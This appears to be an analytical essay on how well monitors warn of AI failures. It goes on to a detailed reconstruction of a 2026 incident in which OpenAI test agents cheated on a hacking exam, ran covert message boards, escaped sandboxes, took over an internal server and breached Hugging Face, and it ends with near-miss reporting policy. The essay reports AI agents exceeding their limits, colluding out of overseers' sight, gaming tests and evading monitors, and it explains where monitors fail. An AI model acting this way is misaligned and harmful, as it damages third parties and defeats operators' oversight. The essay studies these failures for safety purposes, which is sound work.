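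The usual score for a monitor is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, cite a medical example of how this score can mislead. A system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. This fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, for those made before doctors had ordered a first test or treatment for it. The system may have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

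### Warning before a failure starts

De Negri and colleagues designed a test for monitors of any failure with an identifiable starting point, which they call the onset. They set the monitor's alarm threshold so that it flags no more than a chosen share of healthy responses, such as 5 per cent. They then run the monitor on new responses and compare the position of each alarm with the onset.

They studied repetitive text, in which a chatbot gets stuck in a loop until it reaches its length limit. This is a nuisance rather than a serious harm, but it is common and has a clear starting point. For each of 3,630 prompts, they sampled ten responses from three small open models, and people checked where the loops in the test responses began. The monitors were linear probes, simple formulas that turn the activity in one layer of a model into a risk score for each token as the model writes it.

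AUROC showed very little about which monitors could warn of a loop. On one model, Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read, but at the best layer the probe flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the loop began as it did at the worst. A simpler rule, which flags a response when it hits the length limit, had an AUROC above 0.998 on all three models, but it can't fire until the loop has filled the rest of the response.

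With the threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, the basic probes performed as follows:

| Model | First alarm came before the loop | Same figure for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens early |
| Llama | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens early |
| Mistral | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens late |

More elaborate probes raised the median warning on the first two models to as much as 232 tokens early, but on Mistral they still mostly fired late. A model typically writes 200 tokens in a few seconds, which is enough time for software to stop it but not for a person to do so. On kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, the basic probe for Llama gave a warning before only 20 per cent of the loops it detected. Some of the early warnings may also reflect the length of the response rather than signs of a coming loop, since loops on Apertus and Llama usually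 start after a healthy response would have ended.

This does not show how much warning a serious failure would give. An agent may take many steps to break out of its sandbox, which would give a monitor more time than a loop does.

### Predicting that an agent will fail

Most research on warnings for agents counts a run as a failure if the agent doesn't complete its task. Such failures are far more common than serious harm, so researchers have plenty of data, but the results may not carry over to severe failures.

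Evidence that a run is failing often appears late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how strongly each turn in failed conversations and agent runs pointed to the failure. Only 5 to 11 per cent of turns got a high rating, depending on the dataset, and the first of these came on average 59 to 84 per cent of the way through. The models rated completed failures, and hindsight tends to reveal more signs than anyone would have seen at the time, so a live monitor probably has even less evidence to work with.

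Some monitors do fairly well. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one on past runs labelled only as successes or failures. With a threshold meant to flag 10 per cent of successful runs, it caught 56 to 93 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark. Older methods raised alarms just before the run ended. When Huang and colleagues had their monitor look further ahead, its alarms came earlier, but it caught fewer failures on some benchmarks. They measured earliness from the end of the run, so an early alarm could still come after the agent had done the damage.

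*PreAct-Bench* (2026) bears more directly on serious misbehaviour. It cuts off the record of an agent's actions before the first openly unethical step, and a model must predict whether one will follow. De Negri and colleagues note that it uses balanced pairs of ethical and unethical records and sets no limit on false alarms. A good score would therefore not show that a monitor could work well when misconduct is rare.

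A predictor can also score well just by identifying which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, failing once at the easy one and nine times at the hard one. A predictor that gives every attempt at the hard task a high risk score, without looking at any of the attempts, has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 runs, but its scores don't indicate which attempts at either task will fail.

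Real evaluations have the same weakness. In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, over 99.9 per cent of the comparisons behind AUROC were between different tasks or different agents. When they compared only repeated attempts by one agent at one task, monitors that judged runs early had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. They estimate that stopping suspect runs early is worthwhile only once AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93.

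A developer who knows which tasks are risky can still decide where to look. If agents mostly break out of sandboxes when their task is impossible, the developer should watch impossible tasks most closely. But if 1,000 agents have an impossible task, the developer won't know from this which ones to stop.

Monitors can also stop working in a new setting. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a lightweight monitor that learns what healthy runs look like and flags departures from them. After calibration on one model, it flagged 75 per cent of another model's healthy runs on matched tasks, though recalibration largely solved the problem. On runs collected by another project, it had an AUROC of 0.745, but with a threshold meant for 5 per cent false alarms it caught only 4.8 per cent of failures, no better than flagging runs at random. About 61 per cent of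 those failures ended within three steps of their onset, so the monitor had little time to detect them.

### Mistakes without failures, and failures without mistakes

A monitor could look for an agent's first mistake instead of predicting the outcome. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. In 343 runs (14 per cent), the agent solved the task despite a mistake, and in another 588 (23 per cent), it failed without any single decisive mistake.

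Because the sample includes successful runs, their percentages also give a likelihood ratio for each type of task:

| Type of task | Failed runs with a clear first mistake | Solved runs with one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 50% | 44% | 1.1 |
| Computer use | 57% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Science | 72% | 4% | 18 |

The science figure comes from only 102 runs and could easily be far off. In software engineering, even if a monitor spotted mistakes as well as the human annotators did, its flags would barely help predict whether a run would fail. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to failing tests and error messages, which help programming agents recover. Mistakes matter more where agents get less of this feedback.

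Automated judges find mistakes less reliably than people do. None of the six models Rahman and colleagues tested could identify the exact first mistake in more than a third of the failed software or computer-use runs. Some models flagged too many runs and others too few. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82 per cent of the failed runs, but about four in ten of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures.

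To prevent a failure, a flag must also lead to a correction. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed multi-agent runs. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response fully undid the error. Typically, a coordinating agent noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the next step, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

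This result is less damning than it seems, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. If an agent had responded to a flag by undoing its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. A language model also did all the annotation, and no one checked its agreement with human annotators. Dubey's results suggest that alarms can be useful when something acts on them. Rolling flagged runs back to an earlier step and rerunning them from there rescued 45 per cent of failures, compared with 16 per cent for simply trying again.

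### Failures that set off no alarm

About 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs in Rahman and colleagues' data ended on a step that looked correct. Some runs did harm and still counted as successes. In one, an agent that had run out of disk space finished its task after clearing the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. An audit by a language model found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and a simple keyword scan would have missed 77 per cent of them.

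Such failures also distort measurements of how well monitors work. If nobody notices a severe failure, the run is recorded as uneventful. A monitor that misses the same failures as the people checking it will therefore appear to catch a larger share of failures than it does.

Silent failures can last for weeks in a working product. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days in a personal-assistant system. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but people reading its output discovered about 70 per cent of the failures. In one case, a model summarised material that included an error page and sent the user a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face that had not happened, though the company did have a real breach later.

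Wu included only silent failures, so these figures don't show how often automated tests catch failures in general. Wu's review of 15 of the incidents is more informative, because it found that the system's audit rules had prevented none of them, while rules written afterwards could block 87 per cent from recurring. This is good evidence for learning from past failures, but also a reason to doubt that the same rules will anticipate new ones.

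Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems. In 170 of 1,030 attempts, the code passed the available checks but was still insecure. One agent added a length check and renamed some variables around a dangerous command, but left the command in place. Some systems had a second agent review the code, but it didn't stop these cases. The study can't show how many other flaws the reviewers caught. But every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so a reviewer may well have been prone to miss the same flaws as the agent that wrote the code, which would make this a dependent failure.

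### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Suppose that a company's agents make a million runs a year and that ten of these end in severe failure. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the severe failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other runs. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so

$$P(\text{severe failure} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{9}{9 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.0009$$

or about 1 in 1,100. The likelihood ratio is 90, far higher than any in the table of agents' mistakes, but the failures are so rare that nearly every flag is false. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, reading them all will occupy one person for most of a working year.

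Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per run is hard to achieve, because a monitor may check an agent many times during one run. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per check produces a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. To stay at 1 per cent over 50 such checks, the company would need a rate of about 0.02 per cent per check.

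Gao also tested a monitor that predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in material it had read. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. This could happen if, for example, 8 per cent of safe cases looked more suspicious than any unsafe case and the other 92 per cent looked less suspicious. The AUROC would be 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch one unsafe case would also flag 8 per cent of the safe ones. Monitors did much better in two of Gao's other tests, catching 64 and 72 per cent of the target cases at the 5 per cent setting.

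The company can improve its odds by adding a second monitor or by concentrating on the riskiest runs. This table assumes that a second monitor has the same error rates as the first:

| Which runs people review | Severe failures caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the run | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Both of two independent monitors flag it | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
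| Either of two independent monitors flags it | 9.9 | 19,900 | 0.05% |
| Both flag it, but they share half their false alarms | 8.1 | 5,000 | 0.16% |
| One monitor flags it, and it is among the riskiest 2% | 9 | 200 | 4.3% |

Requiring two flags cuts the false alarms a hundredfold if the monitors are independent, but only by half if they tend to flag the same harmless runs. The monitors also need to catch the same failures. Dubey found that a language-model judge caught every case in which an agent drifted from its goal but only 18 per cent of those in which the agent received corrupted information, while a cheaper monitor caught all of the corrupted cases. If the company required both to agree, it would miss at least 82 per cent of the corrupted cases. Such a pair works better when either monitor can raise the alarm, though this also produces more false alarms.

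The last row assumes that only 2 per cent of runs give an agent enough access to do severe harm, and that all ten failures occur in those runs. Ranking runs by potential severity then makes a flag nearly 50 times more likely to be real with the same monitor. But the ranking may be wrong. Few people would have put Claude Haiku's web-form exercise among the riskiest runs before the model sent a false homicide tip to the police.

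Real monitors can raise far fewer alerts than the one in the example. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised few enough for people to read them all, but we can't tell from the number of alerts how many failures it missed. A monitor's catch rate is hard to measure because severe failures are rare. If a monitor catches nine of the ten severe failures in a year, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent.

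How many false alarms a company can tolerate also depends on how it responds to each alarm. Needlessly shutting down a customer's agent 10,000 times a year would be expensive, but pausing it briefly for an automatic check might not be. If pausing reliably prevented severe failures, it would be worthwhile whenever one such failure cost more than about 1,100 times as much as a pause.

### When developers train against the flags

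Developers may also reward a model during training for raising fewer of a monitor's flags. Like other training against a warning sign, this can reduce flags without removing the misbehaviour. De Negri and colleagues note that fine-tuning can change what a probe reads and even hide a harmful state from it.

Suppose that after such training the monitor in the example flags only 0.1 per cent of ordinary runs but catches just three of the ten severe failures. The company now gets about 1,000 flags a year instead of 10,000, and each is about three times as likely to indicate a severe failure. But the monitor now misses seven severe failures a year instead of one. A manager who tracks the number of flags will see a tenfold improvement, even though the monitor has become much worse at catching severe failures.

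The company can guard against this by keeping one monitor out of training and measuring both error rates again whenever the model changes. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would help find common faults, but it would rarely find severe ones, because only about 1 in 140,000 unflagged runs would contain a missed severe failure. To get enough severe cases, the company would have to plant failures of known types, which would show only how well the monitor catches those types.

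## What was seen before the Hugging Face breach, and why it was not stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No other severe AI failure has such a full public record of what people noticed beforehand. That record makes it possible to check whether there were warnings, how closely they resembled the breach, and whether anyone could have known at the time that they mattered.

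The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking exam in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work alone had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

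The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the exam was marked. The agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but they expected the marking to check their method too. OpenAI's version of the exam did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### The signals in order

OpenAI's agents could install programs from Artifactory, a software repository on the company's network. They discovered that they could also leave notes for one another there, and the notes grew into a message board.

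| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who saw it and what they concluded | How closely it resembled the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet from tests that should have been closed | An internal team saw both. OpenAI has not said what the team concluded | Same store, same kind of cooperation, same way out. No known break-in at another company |
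| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Same exam and same methods of cooperation, but inside OpenAI's network |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought the store down | Responders found that the store had an unauthorised administrator. They repaired and rebuilt it, and the exams restarted on 7 July | Agents had taken over a real system, though it was OpenAI's own |
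| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | The breach itself |

The warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach, so people had weeks to step in. By contrast, a monitor that flags a chatbot 200 tokens before it starts to loop leaves no time for a person to act.

The late May sighting was also a chance to remove part of the cause. According to Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk by OpenAI, training of a "highly persistent" model began 16 days later, on 11 June. That model did most of the hacking. OpenAI's technical report says it trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both open, and that some of its other exploits in training earned rewards. Closing the board in May would have given the model less practice in using one. It is uncertain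 how much difference this would have made, because OpenAI later found that agents had also improvised other channels during training.

On 27 June the responders worked out that agents in a hacking exam were using the store both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. Nine days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed.

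The fixes made after the outage lasted about a day. Responders removed the shared password that agents had misused, blocked the weak points they knew about and told the store's maker about the flaw. The exams resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the public internet, and that afternoon they started a new message board. The agents still had large budgets and tasks they could not solve, so they looked for routes the fixes had not closed.

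The July outage was arguably a severe failure in itself, since agents had acted well outside their operator's limits and disabled a real service. That gave people at OpenAI a reason to keep the exams closed until they understood why the outage had happened, whether or not they predicted a worse event.

Even after the breach, OpenAI did not at first suspect its own agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. Investigators made the connection three days later, after a new alert led them to stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

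The agents could have warned OpenAI themselves, as pilots report their own near misses. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI, and none did. Some refused to take part, including one that noted others were breaking into Hugging Face and called it clearly unethical. Refusing was better than joining in, but OpenAI got no warning from these agents because they didn't report what they saw.

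News reports of the missed warnings, such as *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), rely on OpenAI's technical report, so they don't confirm it independently. Wijk and colleagues could check little of the early history, because their agreed period began on 26 June and they saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt. That transcript shows an agent finding a message board and gaining administrator access, as OpenAI says. OpenAI is the only source for the May sighting. The company had little reason to invent a warning it had missed, but it might have left others out.

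### The same signals without the ending

The alert of 27 June looks alarming to anyone who knows about the breach. The responders saw it as coming from a hacking exam, where some network scanning would be normal. But agents in separate sandboxes were cooperating and had a way out of those sandboxes, which was abnormal. The responders identified both facts at the time.

We can't judge how worrying the alert should have been without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's published account doesn't include that number. The closest figure is the roughly 1,000 alerts about its internal coding agents, but those came from a monitor that was not running on these exams.

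In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a much larger number of episodes, in the tens of thousands, in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes included sandbox escapes, attempts to avoid monitors and improvised message boards. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

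This suggests that misbehaviour of this general kind seldom ends in a breach, and that a responder who treated every episode as the start of a disaster would nearly always be wrong. But the total can't serve as the missing count, because it combines successful attempts with failed ones and includes some episodes from tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. Investigators also found many of the episodes only by looking back, so nobody could have dismissed those as warnings at the time.

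OpenAI says it used what it learned from the breach to make its monitors better at finding the same kinds of behaviour in old records. This is a sensible way to look for more cases, but it guarantees that the cases found will look like precursors of this particular breach. A large total may also reflect more searching rather than more danger. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that reports to NASA's confidential aviation reporting system rose tenfold between 1983 and 1991 while accident rates stayed about the same.

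Other sources don't fill the gap. The Decoder notes that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, but a collection of incidents leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. According to Fortune (2026), US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

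OpenAI could use its own records to count the alerts from May to July in which an agent had crossed a boundary. For each alert, it would have to list what the responders decided without knowing the outcome, and what happened next. The alert on 27 June was easy to overlook if it was one of 500, but not if it was one of three.

#### Signals inside the exam

The record does allow a rough calculation at a smaller scale, about which *agents* would join the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose it was 20,000. About 1,200 used the main message board, and 700 of those went on to attack. That leaves 500 board users among the 19,300 agents that did not attack, or 2.6 per cent. If all the attackers had used the board, then

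$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1}{500/19{,}300} \approx 39$$

Using the board was therefore a strong sign that an agent would attack. This sign came early enough to be useful, because the first message on the main board appeared just over two days before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

The figure is less reliable than it looks. The investigators collected transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so they were very unlikely to find an attacker that hadn't used it. The agents also recruited one another, so the 700 attackers are more like one event than 700 separate ones. Nor does the ratio show how often a message board leads to an attack. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May, and most of those boards are not known to have led to anything similar.

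The exam itself is a better candidate for a warning that was visible without hindsight. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the exam but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. OpenAI could have identified the unsolved tasks from old results before the first agent started. It might still have kept them, because an exam measures little if models can already solve every task in it. But it could have given those tasks smaller budgets or watched the agents working on them more closely.

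#### How sure did anyone need to be?

If only 1 in 200 alerts like the one on 27 June led to a breach, stopping the exam every time would mean 200 interruptions for each breach prevented. That is worthwhile if a breach does more harm than 200 interruptions. The real breach led OpenAI to withdraw the exam, shut down the model behind most of the attack and put its largest planned training run on hold. A pause of a few days is a small disruption by comparison, even when the alarm is probably false.

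On 27 June the responders could still reasonably have thought that the chance was much lower than 1 in 200. I find the restart on 7 July harder to defend. By then agents had taken control of a company system, and although two days of repairs had addressed how they did it, nobody had established why.

### Whether it was a one-off

Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the breach as a one-off. They expect later incidents to be less severe because controls have improved, and the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI's technical report similarly calls the breach an "outlier scenario", produced when impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided.

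This view contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the conditions rarely occur together. The second is that they may well occur together again, but better safeguards will now prevent the same result.

The first claim is weak. More than a fifth of the exam's tasks had never been solved, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent. The agents also left messages beyond a single store on a single network. Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. Other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, and Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests. If each of these conditions is common, it is not very surprising that they occurred together.

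The second claim is more plausible. OpenAI has since restricted its test environments and extended its monitoring, and the model misbehaved far less in experiments that used the commercial product's instructions and software. These are stronger reasons to expect fewer breaches by the same route than by other routes. Executives and researchers who replied to this argument in Mills's report said that models often get past safeguards with techniques no person had thought of, and the 5 July repair failed in much the same way.

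One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the breach a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also uses the phrase "warning shot", and warns that many other models will soon have similar abilities. Tens of thousands of smaller episodes suggest that there will be many more warnings, unless future models become better at concealing such episodes.

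The breach was exceptional in scale, though the behaviour behind it was common. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called it the most severe incident the company has seen, and Cotra described it as orders of magnitude larger and more complex than earlier documented cases.

### Why people see a warning and carry on

Organisations with far more experience of danger than AI companies have also carried on despite warnings. Researchers have studied why in experiments, airline records and the histories of two lost space shuttles.

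Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published the best-known experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They gave participants, including NASA managers and contractors, an account of a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission went well. In another, a flaw nearly ruined it and luck saved it. In a third, the same flaw destroyed it. Although the manager made the same decisions each time, participants judged by the outcome, rating the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

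Near misses also affected people's decisions in a simulated Mars rover mission. Participants who knew that earlier drives had narrowly avoided trouble were more willing to drive the rover through bad weather, even though everyone was told the same probability of failure.

Outside a laboratory, people aren't told the probability of failure, so it is partly reasonable for them to take comfort from having survived. The mistake is to take too much comfort, because ten safe outcomes in ten tries are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

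Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, showed that people became more willing to take risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more careful when they saw it as one that had almost happened. An incident report can often describe the same event either way, so its wording may influence the next decision as much as the facts in it.

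Airlines seem to behave similarly. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used US data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether an airline's safety improved after different kinds of event. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other companies'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of danger. Even airlines, which have strong incentives to learn from near misses and decades of practice at it, seem to have learned mainly from the frightening ones, although there may have been less to learn from the others.

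#### Challenger and Columbia

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Hot gas had damaged such seals on several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, engineers studied the damage, concluded it was tolerable and cleared the next flight. They then judged the next case against the damage they had just accepted.

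Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and thought they were being careful, though their behavior is easy to mistake for recklessness. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before. Only somebody who compared the latest damage with the original design would have seen how far the standard had moved.

NASA repeated the pattern with foam strikes, which its engineers had come to accept. Even 65 safe returns in a row would not have ruled out a 4.5 per cent chance of losing the shuttle on each flight. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers asked for an analysis but did not classify the strike as a serious anomaly, and NASA launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, before the analysis was finished. Cameras showed foam hitting Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers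 asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up on its return in February 2003, killing all seven people on board.

The board that investigated the accident found that NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, to be fixed by replacing damaged tiles between flights. This matters as much as the optimism, because a maintenance problem goes to people whose job is to repair the damage, and nobody has the job of asking whether it could destroy the shuttle.

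### What the documents support for OpenAI

The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's failure is that what some employees knew did not reach those who could act on it. OpenAI says this too, and WIRED quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, says the security team was unaware of the agents' covert messages in early July. OpenAI has not explained why the employees who knew about the board did not pass this on. When WIRED asked, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

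There is also good evidence that OpenAI lacked a suitable category for what it saw. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which the company says it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", something to describe in publications. Security incidents had their own procedure, and the responders of 5 July appear to have followed it competently by finding the flaw, closing it and informing the maker. Neither approach required anyone to ask whether agents that had taken over one system would try another. As with the foam, people repaired the damage without addressing its cause.

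Gaps in monitoring contributed too. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these exams. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

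The newspaper saw the messages, so they are strong evidence that schedules influenced decisions about monitoring. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes only from the employees. Neither the messages nor the employees' claim shows that time pressure affected the on-call staff on 27 June or the decision to restart the exams on 7 July.

OpenAI's staff may have judged the June and July events as successes, in the way Dillon and Tinsley describe, but this is conjecture. It would fit the facts, since there was no visible harm outside the company on 27 June, and after the outage people could tell themselves that the alarm had worked and the repair was done. But the responders may instead have thought that scanning was normal in a hacking exam. In that case, they would have misunderstood what was happening, rather than recognized a near miss and drawn the wrong lesson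 from it. Notes the responders made on the day could show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not published any.

The normalisation of deviance is also conjecture, though there is a hint of it. If researchers had been seeing improvised message boards since May, as several told Wijk and colleagues, a board in late June may no longer have surprised them. But Vaughan's explanation requires more than familiarity. People must have made a series of decisions in which they examined the problem, accepted it and then used that acceptance to justify the next decision. The public record contains one decision of this kind before the outage. The case would be strong if staff had already closed ten similar alerts by then, but weak if this was the first, because they would have had little to get used to.

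Outsiders can't yet settle these questions. The agreement between OpenAI and the investigators excluded from the investigation the company's safeguards, its own inquiry and whether the misbehaviour belonged to a wider pattern. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that three people had six days and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out that the model had misled them. They learned a great deal about what the agents did and why, but the public still depends mostly on OpenAI to learn what people at the company saw and decided.

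OpenAI judged those decisions slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary, it wrote that they "should have", and admitted weaknesses in how it passed on and responded to early signs of misalignment.

As its main remedy, OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if it sets off the most severe kind of alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the exam kept running because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Continuing would now require evidence that it was safe, so a responder who found the last ten alerts reassuring would still have to explain this one. The rule covers only alerts the system rates most severe, and a busy team might learn to declare alerts false quickly.

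OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It improved those monitors using records of the breach itself, so detecting this breach was an easier test than detecting the next incident will be. A day's warning is also much shorter than the two weeks that staff had after the alert of 27 June.

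## Whether developers should have to report near misses

When agents got out of OpenAI's closed tests in late May 2026, probably no law required the company to tell anyone. In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argued in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that governments should require developers to report near misses as well as harm. Four months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* had argued that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and precursors better. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

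### A duty or a voluntary channel

Kara begins by noting that people learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government testers, companies that agents had breached, and the developers themselves. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public did not learn of the incidents through them.

Kara would extend the duty to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace to their operators, and show that they had fixed what went wrong. Tracing was a problem in July, when OpenAI took four days to connect the announced intrusion with its own agents.

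The Forum distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a defined threshold, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. It expects a broad legal definition to produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones, and vague wording to make reports hard to compare because companies will interpret it differently. It also thinks companies will share less with one another if what they share could trigger a duty to report.

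The law can easily resolve the worry about sharing by tying the duty to report to the near miss itself, so that a company must file the same report whether or not it has told its competitors.

The worry about volume is harder to answer, since investigators were already looking at tens of thousands of episodes by September. If developers reported 20,000 a year and an official spent half an hour sorting each one, the sorting would take 10,000 hours, or about six people's work for a year. The US nuclear programme discards about 85 per cent of reports at this stage. If the same share of AI reports were discarded, 3,000 would remain, and analysing each one for two days would take about 27 more people. A national agency could employ that many people, but a small state office would struggle to.

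The Forum's alternative has existed since March 2025, when its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements in its first year but describes none of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all members when their models broke into real systems, though this doesn't show that the agreement failed. Developers also can't share or report incidents they haven't noticed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that other developers discovered similar incidents of their own only after OpenAI's breach.

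OpenAI's staff had noticed their near miss, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board. A voluntary channel would have depended on a researcher thinking the board was worth reporting. A legal duty has an advantage over a voluntary channel because a company must build an internal route for reportable events or risk breaking the law. That route would have been useful at OpenAI in June even if no official had read the report.

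*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. One proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. Under that proposal, OpenAI would not have had to report its early warnings.

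Some older industries must report certain events even when nobody is hurt. Nuclear plants must report failed safety functions, and US mines must report roof falls. American aviation, however, relies on voluntary reports for most of its near misses. Engineers can recognise a roof fall without deciding how bad it might have been. The nearest AI equivalent is an event such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that should have been isolated from it.

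### The Hugging Face test

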